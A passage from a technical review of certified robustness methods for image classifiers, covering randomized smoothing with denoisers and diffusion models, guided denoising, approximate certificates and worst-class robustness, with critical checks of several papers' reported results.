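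An attacker limited to a radius of 1 can change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each. Certifying 37% of photographs against such changes lowered clean accuracy by about 19 percentage points. For a radius of 3, the loss was about 32 points.

Certified defences that analyse the network directly also lose accuracy, but for a different reason. Of those that Cohen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the strongest was by Wong and colleagues. It has to restrict training so heavily that many of the network's filters become zero. Smoothing a network of the same small design gave higher certified accuracy than this defence at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing a much larger network did better at every radius.

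### Removing the noise before classifying

Much of the accuracy loss in these early results came from using one network both to handle the noise and to classify the object. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) pass each noisy copy through a separate denoising network and then through an ordinary classifier trained without added noise. Because the denoiser is applied after the noise is added, the usual certified radius still holds.

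The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, not the attacker's changes, and the defender chooses that noise and can generate any amount of it for training. Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser in two ways. One minimises the squared difference between the denoised and clean images. The other, the stability objective, penalises differences between the classifier's predictions on the two images. The second generally worked better, because a small error in the pixels can have a large effect on the classifier's output.

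The classifier stays fixed, so the method also works on a commercial service whose internals the user cannot see. In that case, the user trains the denoiser against substitute classifiers. Salman and colleagues demonstrated this on image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the same system's clean accuracy in brackets.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
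|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| With denoiser, classifier's internals unknown | 31% (56%) | 12% (34%) | 4% (30%) |
| With denoiser, internals known | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | 6% (38%) |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 52% (70%) | 39% (62%) | 29% (50%) |

With the denoiser, a classifier that was useless under noise became usable, but retraining the classifier still worked much better, especially at larger radii. The method was useful for people who could not retrain.

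### Diffusion models as denoisers

Better denoisers reversed that result. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, so it is trained on images with every amount of noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without further training. For a given σ, they found the diffusion step with the matching noise level, rescaled the noisy copy to fit that step, and used the model to estimate the clean image in a single pass. They certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% in 2019.

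Part of the gain comes from a stronger classifier. In tests by Shpilevskiy and colleagues, the classifier was right on 88.6% of clean photographs without a defence and 69.6% with this denoiser at σ = 1.0, a loss of 19 points. The 2019 ResNet-50 that it replaced was less accurate without a defence and lost about 32 points at the same noise level.

A denoiser helps because it has learned from a very large number of images what pictures look like, and because its output resembles the clean images the classifier was trained on. It cannot add information about the picture to a noisy copy.

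The resemblance is imperfect. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the single-step estimate as

denoised image = x + σ(ε − ε̂),

where ε is the noise that was added, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the model's guess at it. Any error in the guess reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, both in pixels and on a measure of visual similarity.

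To fix this, they retrain the classifier. For each training image, they start from random noise, adjust it step by step to maximise the classifier's error on the denoised image, and train on the result. They report new best results for certified accuracy and ACR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The certificate is unaffected because only the base classifier's training has changed, but the defender can no longer use a public classifier without retraining it.

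### Spending the noise over many steps

A one-step denoiser tends to return a blurred average of all the images that could have produced the noisy input. Denoising in many steps gives sharper images, but they may show the wrong thing. Shpilevskiy and colleagues try to keep the sharpness by using the input to guide the denoising throughout the process.

Their system starts from pure noise. At each step the diffusion model predicts a clean image, the system moves that prediction a little towards the real input x, and then it adds fresh noise. Each step reveals something about x, so each gives an attacker some influence. Differential privacy has a rule for adding this up. If the system looks at x several times with independent noise of levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the looks together reveal as much as a single look with noise of level

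1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

Four looks at a pixel with noise level 1, for example, count as one look with noise level 0.5. The system fixes each pixel's total in advance, and later steps do not use a pixel that has reached its total. The ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) then holds for the whole process. Because the total is the same for every input, the noise can vary between steps and pixels without the flaw that invalidated earlier schemes with adaptive noise.

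| ImageNet, 250 photographs | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, single-step denoiser | 69.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| Clean accuracy, guided steps | 70.0% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
| Certified at radius 0, single-step denoiser | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Certified at radius 0, guided steps | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

The guided rows show the version that finishes with a single denoising step once the total is used up. This version gains nothing at σ = 1.0, where a single step already recovers most pictures. Its gains at higher noise are modest given that each figure comes from 250 photographs and has a standard error of about 3 points.

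The paper's proof requires the total for each pixel to be 1/σ², but the published algorithm sets it to 1/σ. The two agree at σ = 1 but differ at 1.5 and 2.0, the settings where the gains appear. This may only be a misprint, but if the experiments followed the algorithm as printed, the guided system received more information about the image at those settings than its certificate allows.

In the same experiments, clean and certified accuracy also moved in opposite directions at a fixed noise level. DensePure, a 2022 method, denoises each noisy copy in many steps and can take a small vote among several denoised versions. At σ = 1.5, increasing the number of versions from one to five raised certified accuracy at radius 0 from 40.0% to 45.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.0% to 55.2%. The vote among versions strengthens whichever class already leads, so it widens narrow majorities on easy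 photographs but settles some ambiguous photographs on the wrong class.

### A certificate for an approximation

All the denoising methods still need many noisy copies. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) present a four-step method that avoids them. They also claim far higher certified accuracy, with a network that has never trained on noise.

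1. Run the network once on the clean image and calculate how its last hidden layer responds to very small changes in the input.
2. Treat the network as if it responded to large changes in the same proportion. Gaussian noise on the image then produces a Gaussian distribution of class scores.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family that is easy to sample from.
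4. Draw 100,000 samples from it, count how often the predicted class leads, calculate a lower confidence bound on that share and insert it in the formula σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The formula is correct when pA is a lower bound on the share of real noisy copies that the network assigns to the class, but here pA bounds a share of samples from the Dirichlet distribution. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error in step 4. Lin and colleagues prove that the error in step 3 is small when the scores vary little, up to a constant whose value they do not give. They do not bound the error in step 2 or subtract either error from the result. Step 2 assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 28.

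Their own comparison on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 shows how far off the approximation is.

| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, network trained without noise | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary smoothing, network trained with noise | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Laplace-bridged, network trained without noise | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

The first and last rows use the same kind of network and the same noise level. Ordinary smoothing, which counts actual votes, gives a provable majority for the correct class on 8.4% of the images, while the approximation gives one on 85.4%. If both rows describe the same smoothed classifier, the approximation must be wrong for about three-quarters of the images.

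The smoothing theorem does not apply to the system's own predictions, which come from a single run on the clean image. If the certificate were read as a claim about those predictions, the figures would also be hard to believe. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 4.2% accuracy. Such a change has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.43, so a network of this type could hardly keep 81.1% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

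The method took 0.7 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary smoothing, and was up to 494 times as fast on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It might be useful for guessing which inputs to certify fully, but its published percentages are not comparable with certified accuracies.

### An estimated Lipschitz constant

The method of Emmanouilidis and colleagues, which fits a Gaussian cloud to each class in the output of a pretrained encoder, is closer to a proof. For the classifier on top of the encoder, the radius follows from algebra and holds whether or not the data are Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption affects only how many inputs get a large radius. Their theorem on approximate clouds shows that certified accuracy falls by at most √(k/2), where k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the fitted one. A divergence of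 0.02 would therefore lower certified accuracy by at most 10 points.

To convert this radius to one for the image, they estimate the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the input with CLEVER, which measures the network's slope at random points around the input and extrapolates to the steepest slope. The estimate can be too low. If the true constant were twice the estimate, the proven radius would be half the reported one. Unlike the Laplace-bridged certificate, this one applies to the deployed classifier, but it depends on an unproven estimate.

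| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clouds, estimated constant | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (2019) | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |

On ImageNet the new method reached 45.7% at a radius of 1 and 31.1% at a radius of 2. In the same comparison, the diffusion denoiser of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 54.3% and 29.5%. Its certificate is valid, but it took 26 minutes per photograph, compared with 2.7 minutes for the new method and 3.0 for ordinary smoothing.

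A proven constant would make these results valid, probably with smaller radii. The encoders of Zeng and colleagues have one by design, but are less accurate as a result.

### Losses that fall on some classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses in a single class. In the interval example, noise above σ = 1.48 makes the smoothed classifier predict B for every input. If 10% of test inputs belong to A, clean accuracy is still 90%, even though every input of class A is misclassified. If most inputs of class B lie far from the interval, they get nearly unanimous votes and large certificates, so the curve still looks excellent. Mohapatra and colleagues identify this as a general consequence of shrinking decision regions, since neighbouring classes gain the space that one class loses. A transformation applied before the noise is added can do similar harm, as the radio filter did to one of eleven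 signal types.

In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to protect the worst-off class during training. They use a confusion matrix with zeros on the diagonal. Each other entry, in row i and column j, is the share of class j that the smoothed classifier assigns to class i, so each column adds up to the error rate of one class. The largest column sum is the worst-class error. They penalise the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is easier to handle in training than the worst-class error itself.

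The eigenvalue is a reasonable proxy for the worst-class error when two classes are each mistaken for the other. It never exceeds that error, and Jin and colleagues bound the error by μ times the eigenvalue, plus a term that shrinks with more training data. They describe μ as a constant that depends on the number of classes and is close to 1 in practice. However, no fixed μ can work for every confusion matrix. Suppose half of all wolves are classified as dogs but only 0.02% of dogs are classified as wolves. The worst-class error is 50%, but the eigenvalue is √(0.5 × 0.0002) = 0.01. A shrinking class produces this kind of one-sided confusion, so the penalty may be weakest where smoothing does the most damage.

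Jin and colleagues report better certified robustness for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A defender can check whether some classes are less robust than others without this theory, by plotting certified accuracy separately for each class.
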